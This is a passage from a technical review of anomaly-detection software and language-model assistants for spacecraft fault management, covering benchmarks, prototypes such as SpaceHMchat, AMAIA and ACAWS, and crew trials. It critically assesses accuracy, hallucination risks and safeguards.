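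### Forecasting and reconstruction

Newer methods mostly use neural networks, programs whose many adjustable numbers are tuned on examples. In one approach, the network learns to predict the next readings from the preceding ones, and the software raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the forecast.

Telemanom, developed by NASA engineers, is the best-known program of this kind for satellites. *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) reports that, by default, Telemanom uses the previous 250 samples from several channels, or streams of measurements, to predict the next ten samples in one channel. The anomaly score is the average difference between the predicted and actual values, and the program adjusts its alarm threshold as these errors change.

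Forecasting suits the pump's speed changes. A network trained on many of them would predict that a motor at 30 °C cools after the current drops. The prediction error stays small if the motor cools as expected and grows if it stays hot. Forecasting is weaker at catching slow faults. When a temperature rises over weeks, the recent readings already include the rise, so a short-range forecast may follow it and never be far wrong.

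Reconstruction methods compress the readings into a few numbers and then rebuild the readings from those numbers, usually with a neural network called an autoencoder. The network learns to do this well for normal data, so a large rebuilding error suggests that something is unusual.

In the simplest version for the pump, the network compresses current and temperature into one number, which it could do by learning the straight line that joins the two normal states. The nearest point on that line to the suspicious reading is 3 amperes at 25 °C, so the network's output would be off by 1 ampere and 5 °C, or about 1.4 units. That would probably set off an alarm. But if the sensors actually read 3 amperes at 25 °C, the network would rebuild the reading perfectly because it lies on the line, even though no pump speed produces it. IMS would flag that reading because it is outside both boxes. A more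 flexible network could learn a better shape than a line, but it might also learn to rebuild faulty readings.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2020) tried automated anomaly detection on SMAP, an uncrewed satellite that measures soil moisture. From August 2017 to May 2018, the system monitored about 750 channels and detected several anomalies that the team verified. One was a partial eclipse, which changed the telemetry although nothing was broken. JPL also ran the system on data from about two months before the satellite's radar failed, and it detected many of the same oddities that reviewers had found after the failure. That is encouraging, but it is easier to recognise a match with a completed investigation than a warning during ordinary operations, when nobody knows which oddities matter.

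### Results on the European benchmark

The European Space Agency (ESA) has published a benchmark for comparing such methods, built over 18 months with Airbus Defence and Space and the Polish company KP Labs. The data comes from uncrewed satellites, so it includes no record of cabin air, crew activity or improvised repairs. The benchmark itself uses data from two missions, with 176 channels and over 1.55 billion data points. Engineers labelled 844 events and classed 148 of them as anomalies.

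In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) compared three methods on a small group of channels from one mission. The first was forecasting with a threshold, as in Telemanom but with a different network. The second was direct classification, in which a network learns from labelled examples to sort stretches of data into normal and anomalous. The third turned the readings into images and classified those. They then searched for smaller versions of each network that might fit on a satellite's computer.

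Their scoring rule counts an anomaly as detected if at least one flagged point overlaps it, with some allowance for early alarms, and counts alarms less than 60 seconds apart as one. Precision (also called positive predictive value) is the share of alarms that match real events, and recall is the share of real events that the software detects. The score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*), which gives precision more weight than recall.

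| Method | Precision | Recall | Score | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, full size | 99.8% | 72.3% | 92.7% | 2,043 KB |
| Forecasting, reduced | 99.9% | 61.6% | 88.8% | 59 KB |
| Direct classification, full size | 95.3% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 1,606 KB |
| Direct classification, reduced | 91.1% | 16.9% | 48.5% | 122 KB |
| Image classification, full size | 50.2% | 43.1% | 48.6% | 8,193 KB |
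| Image classification, reduced | 99.1% | 32.3% | 70.1% | 1,024 KB |

Forecasting did best by a wide margin, and its alarms were almost always right. But the full-size version missed more than a quarter of the events, so the score of 92.7 per cent can mislead. The recall figures are consistent with a test set of about 65 events, of which the full-size version missed roughly 18 and the reduced one roughly 25. With so few events, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

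Goetze and colleagues say they emphasise precision because satellite operators generally mind false alarms more than missed anomalies, since the satellite's own automatic systems provide basic protection. A crew waiting 40 minutes for a reply from Earth might weigh the two differently. If the formula weighted recall as heavily as it now weights precision, the full-size forecasting network would score about 77 per cent and the reduced one about 67, so shrinking the network would appear to sacrifice more performance than it does under the current formula.

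The crew's workload from false alarms is harder to judge because the paper doesn't give a rate per day. A precision near 100 per cent implies very few false alarms on these channels, while the full-size image classifier was wrong about half the time. The benchmark's makers chose this group of channels partly because it does not depend strongly on other channels or subsystems. The results are therefore little guide to faults that show up mainly in the relationship between subsystems, or to how many false alarms a whole spacecraft would produce.

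The scoring rule also gives an alarm in the last minute of an anomaly the same credit as one in the first, although the delay could use up most of the time to effect.

Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle. The reduced forecasting network uses 0.36 per cent of the 16 megabytes of memory on a typical CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, while the full-size version uses about 12 per cent. It also needs 99.4 per cent fewer arithmetic operations. These figures are estimates from profiling software, and Goetze and colleagues have not yet studied energy use and response time. The adaptive threshold adds further computation because it works on batches of data. Direct classification needs no such threshold, so it is simpler to run live, but its reduced version caught only about one event in six.

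### What test histories add

A new spacecraft has no past flights to learn from. For Ares I-X, the uncrewed test flight of a planned NASA rocket, Iverson and colleagues trained IMS on data from Space Shuttle boosters, because the new rocket's first stage was derived from them. For the equipment that would fuel the later Ares I rocket with liquid hydrogen, they planned to start with simulated data, then train on repeated fuelling tests before the first launch. They expected to need data from that launch, and perhaps three or four more, to capture normal operations well.

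Tests also supply examples of faults. Engineers can break something on purpose, or alter a recording to look as if something broke, and learn the pattern that results. NASA altered recordings this way to test ACAWS on Orion data. Frank explains that the recordings came partly from the real spacecraft during checkout and partly from test and simulation systems. For Ares I-X, the team wrote simple scripts that replaced stretches of Shuttle data with simulated faults.

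Simulated failures help engineers set thresholds, but they can be too easy to detect. A script might lower a pressure reading suddenly, while a real leak would lower it gradually and disturb other readings. Martin, Schwabacher and Matthews, in *Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Performance for the Ares I-X Ground Diagnostic Prototype*, caution that how well IMS detects failures in real operations may depend on how realistically the team simulated them.

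Test records are also useful for tracking individual parts, since a part's earlier tests could give the crew a baseline for it. Two pumps of the same design may draw slightly different currents, and a warning system based only on the average would either allow too much variation or flag a healthy pump. Iverson and colleagues point out that a part can pass a test with every reading inside its limits and still behave differently than it did last time. Engineers can easily overlook this change when they compare graphs one measurement at a time.

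### Where test histories mislead

Data from ground tests can differ from flight data even when the equipment is healthy. Warm air rises on Earth and carries heat away from equipment, but in weightlessness it stays around the equipment unless a fan moves it. A motor that settled at 30 °C in an air-filled test chamber might therefore run hotter in a spacecraft cabin. Software trained only on ground data would raise a false alarm, and if engineers widened the normal range to prevent this, the software might miss real overheating. Iverson and colleagues list similar problems on the ground. Launches in hot, humid weather produce different data from launches on a winter night, and a simulator may be too crude to capture subtle features of the hardware.

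Operating modes cause trouble too, because behaviour that is normal in one can be a sign of a fault in another. The Ares I-X team planned to combine three programs to deal with this. The first would use rules to work out the current mode. IMS would then load the model for that mode and detect anomalies, and the TEAMS software would use an engineering model to help operators find the cause.

Normal behaviour also drifts as equipment ages. De Canio and colleagues used data from the first mission in ESA's benchmark to study how a forecasting network performs under such drift. They compared three ways of updating the network every month, training on the first three weeks and testing on the last. The first method retrained it on the whole history, the second used only the current month's data, and the third added a small sample of older data to the current month's.

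Training on only the current month's data used about 90 per cent less memory than retraining on everything, but made the forecasting error three to four times larger. The network had lost much of what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding a sample of older data (a tenth in this setup) brought the error close to that of full retraining and used about 72 per cent less memory. On the largest group, with 56 channels, the error was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for full retraining. On the two smaller groups, it was slightly lower than with full retraining.

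That matters for a ship with limited computers and long gaps in contact with Earth, though De Canio and colleagues had ground systems in mind. They measured only forecasting error, and a better forecast does not guarantee better fault detection. Monthly retraining could hide a fault. If the pump's motor runs half a degree hotter every month because a bearing is wearing out, the model will learn the latest temperature as normal with each update. One precaution would be to keep a fixed copy of the original model and compare the pump's readings with both models' forecasts.

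The shortage of recorded faults is the hardest limit to remove. Goetze and colleagues cite a study of seven spacecraft over more than a decade that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies. These involved different equipment and causes, so there are very few examples of any one failure. The Ares I-X team had so few examples that it counted individual moments within a flight as separate ones. This produces more data points, but all the moments from one simulated leak still describe the same leak.

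### The NEC and Lockheed Martin tool

Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion for NASA, has used a tool from the Japanese company NEC to learn the spacecraft's normal behaviour from its tests. NEC's *System Invariant Analysis Technology* describes how the tool, SIAT, learns relationships between sensors from periods of normal operation, then checks for departures from them. For example, if a pump's current and coolant flow have always risen together, a rise in current without a rise in flow breaks the relationship, even when both readings are within their limits.

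Lockheed Martin's *Swiftly gaining holistic views of space systems with AI* (2022) reports that SIAT and the company's own analysis software took four hours to build a model of Orion's normal operations from nearly 150,000 sensors, with over 22 billion "logical relationships". That is about 150,000 squared, so the figure appears to count every possible pairing of sensors, in both directions. Most of those pairs probably have no useful connection. The company doesn't report how many relationships hold reliably or how many faults the tool found or missed, which would be more informative.

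Lockheed Martin planned to use the model to compare later Orion vehicles with earlier ones during testing. This is a good use of test history because a difference between two supposedly identical spacecraft can reveal a bad part before launch.

Some secondary reports claim that SIAT monitored Artemis II, the crewed Orion flight around the Moon. In *Artemis II Co-Pilot*, Attkisson writes that the tool "continues to operate during flight" but names no source. The article also calls Orion the rocket, when it is the spacecraft.

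Lockheed Martin and NEC describe SIAT as a tool used on the ground. When they extended their partnership, Lockheed Martin (2021) mentioned "operational mission requirements" as well as production, which shows an interest in using SIAT in flight, not that it had been deployed there. A year later, the company described using it in design, production and testing, before any use in mission operations. In an NEC video, Lockheed Martin's artificial intelligence manager says the focus is on assembly, test and launch operations, including tests that simulate the space environment. According to NEC, Steve Jolly, a chief engineer at Lockheed Martin, envisions an onboard assistant for astronauts in the future.

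These statements all predate Artemis II, so they cannot rule out a later decision to use the tool in flight. The licence that Lockheed Martin announced in 2022 ran through 2024 and the mission flew after that, though the companies may have renewed it. There is no known confirmation from NASA, NEC or Lockheed Martin that SIAT monitored the flight, and no account of whether it ran on Orion or on the ground, or whether astronauts or flight controllers saw its output. Artemis II should therefore not count as evidence that the tool works for a crew.

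## What do language models add, and what new errors do they bring?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. In a monitoring assistant, the model lets the crew ask questions in ordinary words and turns manuals and the output of other programs into a readable answer. In most designs, it does not detect anomalies. It also brings a new kind of error, a confident, well-written explanation that the spacecraft's data do not support.

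### Retrieval, tools and conversation

A language model may not have been trained on a spacecraft's manuals, and its training data may be out of date. Most assistants therefore search a document collection first and give the model the relevant passages along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025) describe the usual steps in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*. A script splits the manuals into short chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then converts the question in the same way and picks the chunks with the closest numbers.

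Manuals do not contain live data, such as a pump's current temperature. To get it, the language model writes a request in a fixed format that specifies, for example, a sensor and a time period. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result. The model can use the same method, known as a tool call, to start an anomaly detector or a simulation. It may make several calls before it drafts an answer, and the crew can then ask follow-up questions.

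A prototype by Campanelli and Hiebl at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) keeps fault detection separate from description. It runs alongside a NASA simulator for small satellites. One program checks telemetry against fixed rules, such as a minimum battery voltage, and posts an alert when a reading breaks a rule. The language model has no part in this step and begins a diagnosis only when an operator asks for one. If the rules miss a fault, the operator may have no reason to ask. The model also writes regular status summaries from the latest readings and alerts. When the rules have missed a fault, a summary could easily describe the satellite as healthy, which would reassure the operator without adding any evidence.

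### Four systems, from proposal to daily use

Campanelli and Hiebl tested the DLR agent on one fault by halving the output of a simulated solar panel, which made the battery begin to drain. The alert reported 23.5 volts, half a volt below the limit. When the operator asked for a diagnosis, the agent fetched the current readings and found a low solar-array voltage even though the satellite was in sunlight. It retrieved a procedure, suggested that a panel might have degraded, and proposed switching off a non-essential load. The operator approved the command, and the battery drained more slowly.

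This shows that the parts can work together, but Campanelli and Hiebl left measures of accuracy to future work. Their published account of the agent's reasoning gives "the recently simulated panel degradation" as a cause, which telemetry could not have revealed. Either the language model had information that a real operator would lack, or the account is partly an illustration. The procedure also suggested checking the health of individual panels if possible, but the account includes no such check.

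*Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) describes METIS, the Mars Exploration Telemetry-Driven Information System, which is meant for astronauts. One program monitors telemetry and passes anomalies to another, which looks for a similar past case and its solution. Two more programs adjust the mission plan and carry it out, so METIS would do more than advise. If METIS finds no suitable case, it refers the problem to controllers on Earth, who may be too far away to help in time. Its developers have tested some components on data from Columbus, the European laboratory on the ISS. A language model is a proposed addition to the system.

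ESA already uses an assistant that, by its description, helps flight controllers find the root causes of anomalies, which they otherwise investigate by hand. According to Campanelli and Hiebl, it also correlates telemetry with historical data. According to ESA's undated web page, the assistant is in operation on "only two" missions. The page gives no figure for how often its suggested causes are right.

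ESA has several tools that are easy to confuse with this one. OCAI searches and correlates information from different systems. *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the missions at ESA's operations centre have adopted it. AIIA helps engineers investigate incidents at ground stations, while a separate suite, SMAI, looks for anomalies in satellite telemetry. ESA's and DLR's control centres use both as beta products. OCAI's wide adoption suggests that controllers value better search, but it is not evidence that the root-cause assistant gives correct diagnoses.

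SpaceHMchat has the most detailed published results of the four. Di, Zhao and colleagues developed it for ground teams that look after the power systems of very large groups of satellites (*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, 2026). They want junior staff to handle routine problems through a chat window, leaving experts free for harder ones. To test it, they built a hardware copy of a satellite power system with 33 sensors and introduced 17 types of fault.

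The language model first works out what the power system is doing, such as charging its batteries in sunlight. It follows decision steps that engineers write into its instructions. It gave the right answer in all 50 tests, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

For anomaly detection, the language model only starts whichever detector the user chooses. It wrote 250 of 251 tool requests in the correct format, but Di and colleagues don't report how many anomalies were found, because that depends on the detector. A language model with extra training on labelled faults then itself diagnoses the fault directly from the readings. It named the right fault in 89.43 per cent of more than 85,000 samples and the wrong one in roughly 9,000. Its instructions list the possible fault types, so it can misname a fault that is not on the list, as the dependency matrix can.

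| System | Intended user | Data | Test and result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METIS | Astronauts | Telemetry from the Columbus module | Some components tested; no result for the language model | Language model proposed |
| DLR agent | Satellite operators | Simulated small satellite | Handled one solar-panel fault; accuracy not measured | Prototype |
| ESA root-cause assistant | Flight controllers | Telemetry and historical data | No accuracy figure given | In use on two missions |
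| SpaceHMchat | Ground teams for satellite power systems | Hardware test bed with 17 fault types | Named 89.4% of faults correctly | Research prototype |

None of these results comes from a crew resolving a fault with the assistant's help, which is how researchers have tested another assistant, Daphne-AT.

Two of SpaceHMchat's published examples cover the same 52 seconds of data. In one, the language model identified the operating mode, checked that each reading was within its permitted range, and recorded the data as normal. In the other, a separate detector flagged the data as anomalous. Either the detector raised a false alarm or the language model missed a real anomaly. A language model that checks readings one at a time against wide limits has the same weakness as an ordinary alarm, but its several lines of orderly reasoning make the check look more thorough.

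### "Why is carbon dioxide rising?"

The French space agency, CNES, is developing an assistant called AMAIA that crews could use without a link to Earth. In *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations*, Baron, Marche and colleagues (2025) explain that a small, fast program handles common requests. If an astronaut asks for the current carbon dioxide level, this program recognises the request, reads the sensor and replies in about 0.2 seconds. A question about why the level is rising needs more than one reading, so it goes to a language model.

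Suppose the cause is again a stuck valve in the carbon dioxide removal unit. The language model might first request the past day's carbon dioxide readings, and the software would return data showing a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 kilopascals in four hours. The model could request the state of the unit's fan and valve, and search the manuals and maintenance logs for similar cases. The search might find a troubleshooting page that lists a stuck valve, a failed fan, a faulty sensor and heavy exercise by the crew as possible causes.

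If the fan is running and nobody has exercised, the remaining possible causes are the valve and the sensor, which form an ambiguity group. A good answer would report the rise, name both possible causes and suggest comparing the reading with a second sensor. A worse answer that named only the valve could sound just as convincing.

Errors can enter before that final answer. The troubleshooting page may describe an earlier version of the removal unit, and the search may rank it above the current page because its wording closely matches the question. Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a repair step from a warning printed at the start of the procedure.

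Old anomaly reports have similar problems. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineer who first notices an incident at an ESA ground station assigns it a probable cause. More experienced engineers may later change it, but the reason is not officially recorded. If the collection contains both versions, a search could return the cause that engineers had since replaced.

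Language models can also get units wrong. AMAIA's published format for sensor results includes a field for the unit but makes it optional, so a sensor might return only "0.4". If that value is in kilopascals, it equals about 3 millimetres of mercury, another common unit for cabin air. A language model that reads it as 0.4 millimetres of mercury will report a level less than a seventh of the true one, and may classify a rise as harmless.

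The language model can also invent a reading. Di and colleagues asked an ordinary model, without SpaceHMchat's instructions and tools, about the same 52 seconds of test data. Its answer gave a solar-array voltage of 29.42 volts, while SpaceHMchat's answer used 28.746. It also described the satellite's attitude control and communications as healthy, although the test bed contains only a power system.

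Bensch and colleagues describe a more dangerous hypothetical case, in which an astronaut on a spacewalk asks a language model how to fix a component, but the model has no manual for it. The model may make up plausible steps that call for the wrong tool. They point out that it presents invented advice as confidently as accurate advice, so the astronaut can't easily tell them apart. Their paper discusses models from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may invent less, but the crew would still need a way to check the advice.

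### A correct diagnosis with doubtful reasons

An explanation can also cite real readings that do not support it. In another published example, SpaceHMchat diagnosed a break in the circuit of one of three battery packs. The solar panels were in darkness, so the batteries had to supply all the power. SpaceHMchat's explanation cites zero current from the suspect pack, 0.34 and 0.35 amperes from the other two, and a power of 16.8 watts at 16.4 volts.

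These figures are inconsistent. Two packs supplying 0.69 amperes at 16.4 volts would provide only about 11 watts. A third working pack would supply almost exactly the rest of the reported power, so a broken current sensor fits these numbers better than a broken battery circuit. The power reading may come from a different part of the system, which could account for the mismatch. Di and colleagues present the diagnosis as a success, and it is probably right, since they introduced the faults themselves. But the explanation doesn't mention the discrepancy, and a crew could read it without noticing that another cause fits.

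A diagnosis can be correct while its explanation is unreliable. SpaceHMchat's accuracy of 89.43 per cent measures only how often it named the right fault. An astronaut deciding whether to replace a battery or check a sensor also needs the explanation to be sound.

### Safeguards, and how well they work

Many of these systems show which documents an answer came from, so that a reader can check it. In 50 tests, SpaceHMchat gave 965 citations, and Di and colleagues traced 939 of them (97 per cent) to a real document. They attribute the other 26 to references lost while the model was writing, and say that the content itself was in the collection. The count does not measure whether each document supports the sentence that cites it. SpaceHMchat also averaged about 19 citations per test, far more than a crew could check during an emergency.

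Citations would be more useful if each one opened the exact passage and showed its version and date. An assistant could also exclude superseded procedures from its searches, though this would work only if someone kept the document records up to date.

A structured query is safer than a text search for retrieving numbers. Bensch and colleagues explain that the lists of numbers used for text retrieval capture the meaning of words well but often represent quantities badly. A search may treat a passage about 20 °C and one about 30 °C as nearly the same. A query to a telemetry database specifies a sensor and period, and can return the value with its unit and time. Software could then insert the value directly into the answer, so the language model never has to reproduce it.

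Li and Whittle (2025), in *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, argue that retrieval is not enough for precise calculation either. If carbon dioxide is rising, the crew will want to know how long they have. A procedure might contain the safe limit, but when the cabin will reach it depends on the cabin's size, the number of people and how hard they are working. The paper's proof of concept, RASAGE, helps plan spacewalks. It passes calculations of this kind to separate physical models, and the language model then explains the results. Li and Whittle have outlined a plan to test whether this improves crews' decisions.

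Knowledge graphs can help answer questions that involve several documents. A knowledge graph stores items such as components, sensors and procedures, along with the links between them. Software could follow links from the carbon dioxide removal unit to its valve, the valve's position sensor and the repair procedure. An ordinary text search might miss the sensor if the procedure does not mention it by name. Bensch and colleagues note that astronauts' procedures often refer to other procedures, which suits them to a knowledge graph.

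Like an engineering model, a graph needs updating whenever the crew changes the equipment. Bensch and colleagues also suggest building parts of the graph automatically from manuals, which would save a lot of work but could add wrong links.

The assistant should also decline to name a cause when the evidence is missing. METIS does something similar when it finds no matching case. NealAI, a chat assistant developed by DLR and ESA, has a narrower form of refusal. In July 2025 it answered questions from an astronaut on the ISS who was controlling robots on the ground. After drafting an answer, its language model checks in a second pass whether the draft is relevant to the mission (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025, *NealAI*). This check blocked the answers when the astronaut tested NealAI with arithmetic questions. But it tests relevance rather than evidence, so a false claim about the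 robots could still pass.

NealAI has a better safeguard for instructions. When the astronaut asks how to make its humanoid robot perform an action that is currently unavailable, a separate planning program works out the missing steps. To pick up an object from a table, for example, the robot may first have to locate the table, drive to it and find the object. The language model only puts the plan into words. A monitoring assistant could use the same approach for repairs, with ordinary software checking that every valve and switch is in the right position before the language model presents the next step.

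A person can check the procedure too. The DLR agent shows the operator each proposed command with a reason and waits for approval. The operator would catch an obviously bad command, but the same language model produces both the diagnosis and its justification. NASA's Ames Research Center has proposed an architecture that limits an agent's authority, a safeguard that would not depend on the operator spotting a bad explanation.

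Few tests measure the effect of any one safeguard. Di and colleagues show SpaceHMchat's answers beside those of an ordinary language model, and SpaceHMchat's are clearly better. But the ordinary model lacked the instructions, the fault training, the documents and access to the data files, so it is unclear which of these helped most. Baron and colleagues noticed more relevant and factual answers when AMAIA used retrieval, but they have not yet formally measured its accuracy. Li and Whittle cite NASA research in which retrieval made a language model's solutions more feasible and correct, though on a different task.

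ESA's ground-station work has a similar gap. Policella and colleagues list success measures for the incident assistant, but none directly counts how often it suggests a wrong cause. The measures include how many people keep using the assistant, how much time it saves and how well it supports a conclusion about the cause.

### Running without a link to Earth

Many chatbots run in large data centres on Earth, too far away for a crew near Mars to hold a conversation with them. The whole assistant, including its documents and search software, would have to be on board. The 2025 prototypes show that a useful language model can fit on one powerful computer, though most of those computers were on Earth.

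AMAIA runs on a desktop-class machine with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which also handles speech. Its language model has about 24 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 48 gigabytes, twice the card's memory, so Baron and colleagues use a quantized version, which stores the parameters less precisely. At 4 bits each, they would need about 12 gigabytes.

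The language model takes about 5 seconds to answer a simple question, 6 to 8 seconds for one that needs a document search, and 8 to 12 seconds for a task with several steps. These delays are short compared with a 40-minute wait for a reply from Earth, but they are too long for the first warning of a sudden pressure loss. A crew of six used AMAIA through text chat during a month-long simulated Mars mission and liked the interface, but their feedback does not measure how often its answers were right.

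NealAI runs a quantized version of Mistral Small 3.2 on a computer with two 48-gigabyte graphics cards. Knestel and colleagues noticed no loss in performance from quantization, and processing took 4.5 seconds on average. In early tests, answers got worse as the model was given more text, so they switched off its access to earlier questions in the conversation. That would be awkward during a long fault investigation, because the crew would have to tell the model again what they had already checked. NealAI ran on the ground beside the robots, so its use from the ISS does not show that the same hardware would work in space.

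SpaceHMchat would be harder to run aboard a spacecraft. Di and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model for naming faults but a 235-billion-parameter one for the other tasks they compared. The larger model would need about 118 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, even at 4 bits each. SpaceHMchat also took just over two minutes for each search covering causes, risks or repairs. Di and colleagues recommend adding web searches for recent information, but a crew couldn't use these during a communications blackout.

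At least one language model has been tested in orbit. Li and Whittle report that in mid-2024 Booz Allen Hamilton and Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran a model with document retrieval on Spaceborne Computer-2, a computer aboard the ISS, to help with certain maintenance and repair procedures. The test shows that such software can run on a spacecraft without a connection to Earth, but not that its advice is reliable enough for an emergency.

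For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (2025), Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed 3 astronauts and 12 other specialists. One engineer said that hardware built to withstand radiation has limited electrical power and computing capacity. A small assistant could be difficult to fit into a spacesuit, though a spacecraft could carry a larger computer and send answers to the suit. Another engineer wanted equipment to work "ten times out of ten", and an astronaut instructor preferred to keep such assistants in a supporting role until their answers were reliable.

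The documents on board would also need regular updates. If engineers on Earth discover a mistake in a repair procedure during a two-week blackout, the assistant will keep retrieving and accurately citing the old version. As a simple precaution, the assistant could show beside each procedure the date of its last update from Earth and any repairs recorded since.

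## Have such assistants helped crews in trials?

In most trials, people handled faults faster or more successfully with an assistant than without one. The main exception was one of the most realistic comparisons, in which professionals who spent 45 days in a mock spacecraft were not significantly faster with an assistant called Daphne-AT than with a one-page emergency chart. All the dangerous faults in these trials were simulated, and few of the participants were astronauts.

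### Elsie and Besi

In the late 2000s, NASA's Ames Research Center compared two designs for managing faults in Orion's cockpit. Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues (2009) write in *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* that the first design, Elsie, had alarms that deliberately copied the Shuttle's, including their limitations. Operators had to work out what had failed and then find the right checklist through a menu. In the second design, Besi, software diagnosed the fault and opened the matching checklist. Both designs had electronic checklists and on-screen switches, so even Elsie improved on the Shuttle's paper checklists and switch panels.

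Eight trained participants dealt with one or more malfunctions during simulated ascents, some with Elsie and some with Besi. At the same time, they had to respond when symbols on the main flight display changed colour. With Besi, they worked faster and more accurately and reported less workload, particularly when managing more than one malfunction. They also missed fewer colour changes, and eye tracking showed that they looked back at the flight display more often while working on a malfunction.

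Automated diagnosis saved about 19 seconds, and opening the checklist automatically saved another 20. An ascent takes only around ten minutes, so 39 seconds is a lot. Linking fault messages to checklists also needed very little software compared with the diagnosis. A spacecraft without automated diagnosis could still open checklists this way if a crew member picked the fault message, though a wrong choice would bring up the wrong checklist.

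Elsie's operators spent much of their time reading. They averaged 31 seconds on fault messages, menus and similar text, compared with 11 seconds for Besi's operators. Hayashi and colleagues recommend automating tasks that require reading wherever possible, and otherwise laying out crowded displays so that operators don't have to search them.

Better displays can help even without diagnostic software. Hayashi and colleagues also describe an earlier NASA test in which crews from the astronaut office tried redesigned Shuttle displays. In the busiest scenarios, with several unrelated malfunctions close together, the crews failed to recognise 30 per cent of the problems when using the old displays and 10 per cent when using the new ones. The slowest quarter of diagnoses took almost two minutes on average with the old displays and 76 seconds with the new. Practice may explain some of the improvement,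 since the crews used the old displays first and the new ones several months later. But the test suggests that Besi's advantage might have been smaller if Elsie's alarms had not been Shuttle-style.

NASA never installed the redesigned displays in the Shuttle, for lack of time and money. Two contributors to the Besi study, Robert McCann and Lilly Spirkovska, later worked on ACAWS, which also diagnoses faults and brings up procedures.

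### Habitat tests under communication delay

Flight controllers first evaluated ACAWS in September 2011, during the desert trial of NASA's mock habitat. Only three took part, and they liked it, according to *A system for fault management for NASA's Deep Space Habitat* by Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues. The trial's main aim was to get the software working on real equipment.

In June 2012, NASA used the habitat to study communication delay. Crews and flight controllers worked through routine activities, system failures and medical emergencies. The delay was 1.2 to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid, and 300 seconds for Mars, well short of the maximum delay to Mars. NASA ran each combination of scenario and delay with the space station's current methods, and also with a set of aids that included planning software, fault-management software, new displays and new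 rules for communicating with the ground.

Frank reports that workload generally rose with the delay for both crews and controllers. The aids reduced workload for both groups and helped them coordinate. But NASA introduced the aids together, so the workload results can't show how much of the reduction came from ACAWS.

One flight controller said that ACAWS gave the crew useful direction, so "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". A crew member had already finished the procedure ACAWS recommended when the ground confirmed that it was the right one. This is what designers want under a five-minute delay, provided the recommendation is correct. If it had been wrong, the ground's answer would have come too late to stop the crew.

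The ACAWS team had used these same power failures in the desert the year before, and had improved the diagnostic software between the two trials. Colombano and colleagues had chosen failures that required substantial knowledge of the system and could be mistaken for one another, but were simple enough to explain in a demonstration. The tests are therefore good evidence that ACAWS can guide a crew through faults in its model, but almost no evidence of how it would handle other faults.

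In September 2012, one active NASA astronaut and three stand-ins lived in the habitat for ten days and communicated with flight controllers over a simulated delay. ACAWS diagnosed simulated failures in the ports that supplied the habitat's power, and separate control software then advised the crew on switching to another source. In some runs, the crew did all the switching by hand. In others, the software made each change after the crew approved it, or made the changes on its own and notified them afterwards.

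To make the failures urgent, the team required the crew to recover the oxygen and carbon dioxide sensors within ten minutes. Colombano and colleagues show that ACAWS produced correct diagnoses, but they don't report how the three ways of working compared for speed or errors. After these tests, the ACAWS team planned to extend the software to handle several faults at once. NASA's habitat researchers later turned to running a habitat with nobody on board, and in 2018 they reported a test of eight scenarios in which software controlled the power and life support itself.

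### Seven months on the space station

Astronauts on the ISS have used fault-management software on real equipment, though not on equipment that kept them alive. In a trial that NASA reported in 2015, they managed the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, which checks the station's water quality, and the station's support computers, a group of laptops. Ground teams normally do both jobs. NASA picked these systems because a deep-space crew might have to manage similar ones without help from the ground.

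The software monitored the laptops through 161 data items. For the analyser, it both looked for faults and planned the work. A plan could contain up to six of 12 possible activities and had to satisfy ten constraints. The astronauts also got schematics, short guides and data displays that crews don't normally have. The software ran continuously for seven months, and crews used it 22 times to manage the two systems. The software and crew together had a success rate of 88 per cent on the analyser.

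This rate measures how well the analyser's activity was managed overall, rather than the accuracy of the software's diagnoses alone. It covers planning as well as faults, and the astronauts' decisions as well as the software's advice, so it doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the crew's. Frank gives a rate only for the analyser because it was the only one of the two systems with ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what had really happened.

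The success rate can't be a simple share of the 22 occasions either, since 19 successes would be 86 per cent and 20 would be 91. Frank's account also omits the number of real faults. If the analyser had few or none in seven months, the success rate would mostly reflect routine scheduling.

The trial shows that a crew with suitable software can do a job that ground teams normally do, and get it right most of the time. It doesn't show how much the software helped, because no astronauts did the same work without it and Frank gives no comparable rate for the ground teams. Failing about one time in eight may be tolerable for a water analyser, which the crew can run again, but it would not be for a pressure leak.

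The same NASA project also tested automated procedures on the station, and reported this work in 2015 too. An operator could start up or shut down a rack of scientific equipment with a single action. The procedure issued 59 commands, monitored 236 data items and included steps to detect and recover from faults. It did work that three flight controllers normally do. NASA first ran it from the ground, and then astronauts ran it. Frank reports that NASA was extending the work so that astronauts could also decide when to run the procedure.

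### What flight controllers thought of ACAWS on Orion

The largest test of ACAWS used data from Orion's first flight, in December 2014. NASA's flight controllers evaluated the results in a simulated control centre, where they and a crew could see the software's output. According to Frank, the controllers concluded that it would help them understand failures rapidly and respond "more quickly and accurately with adequate training and familiarity".

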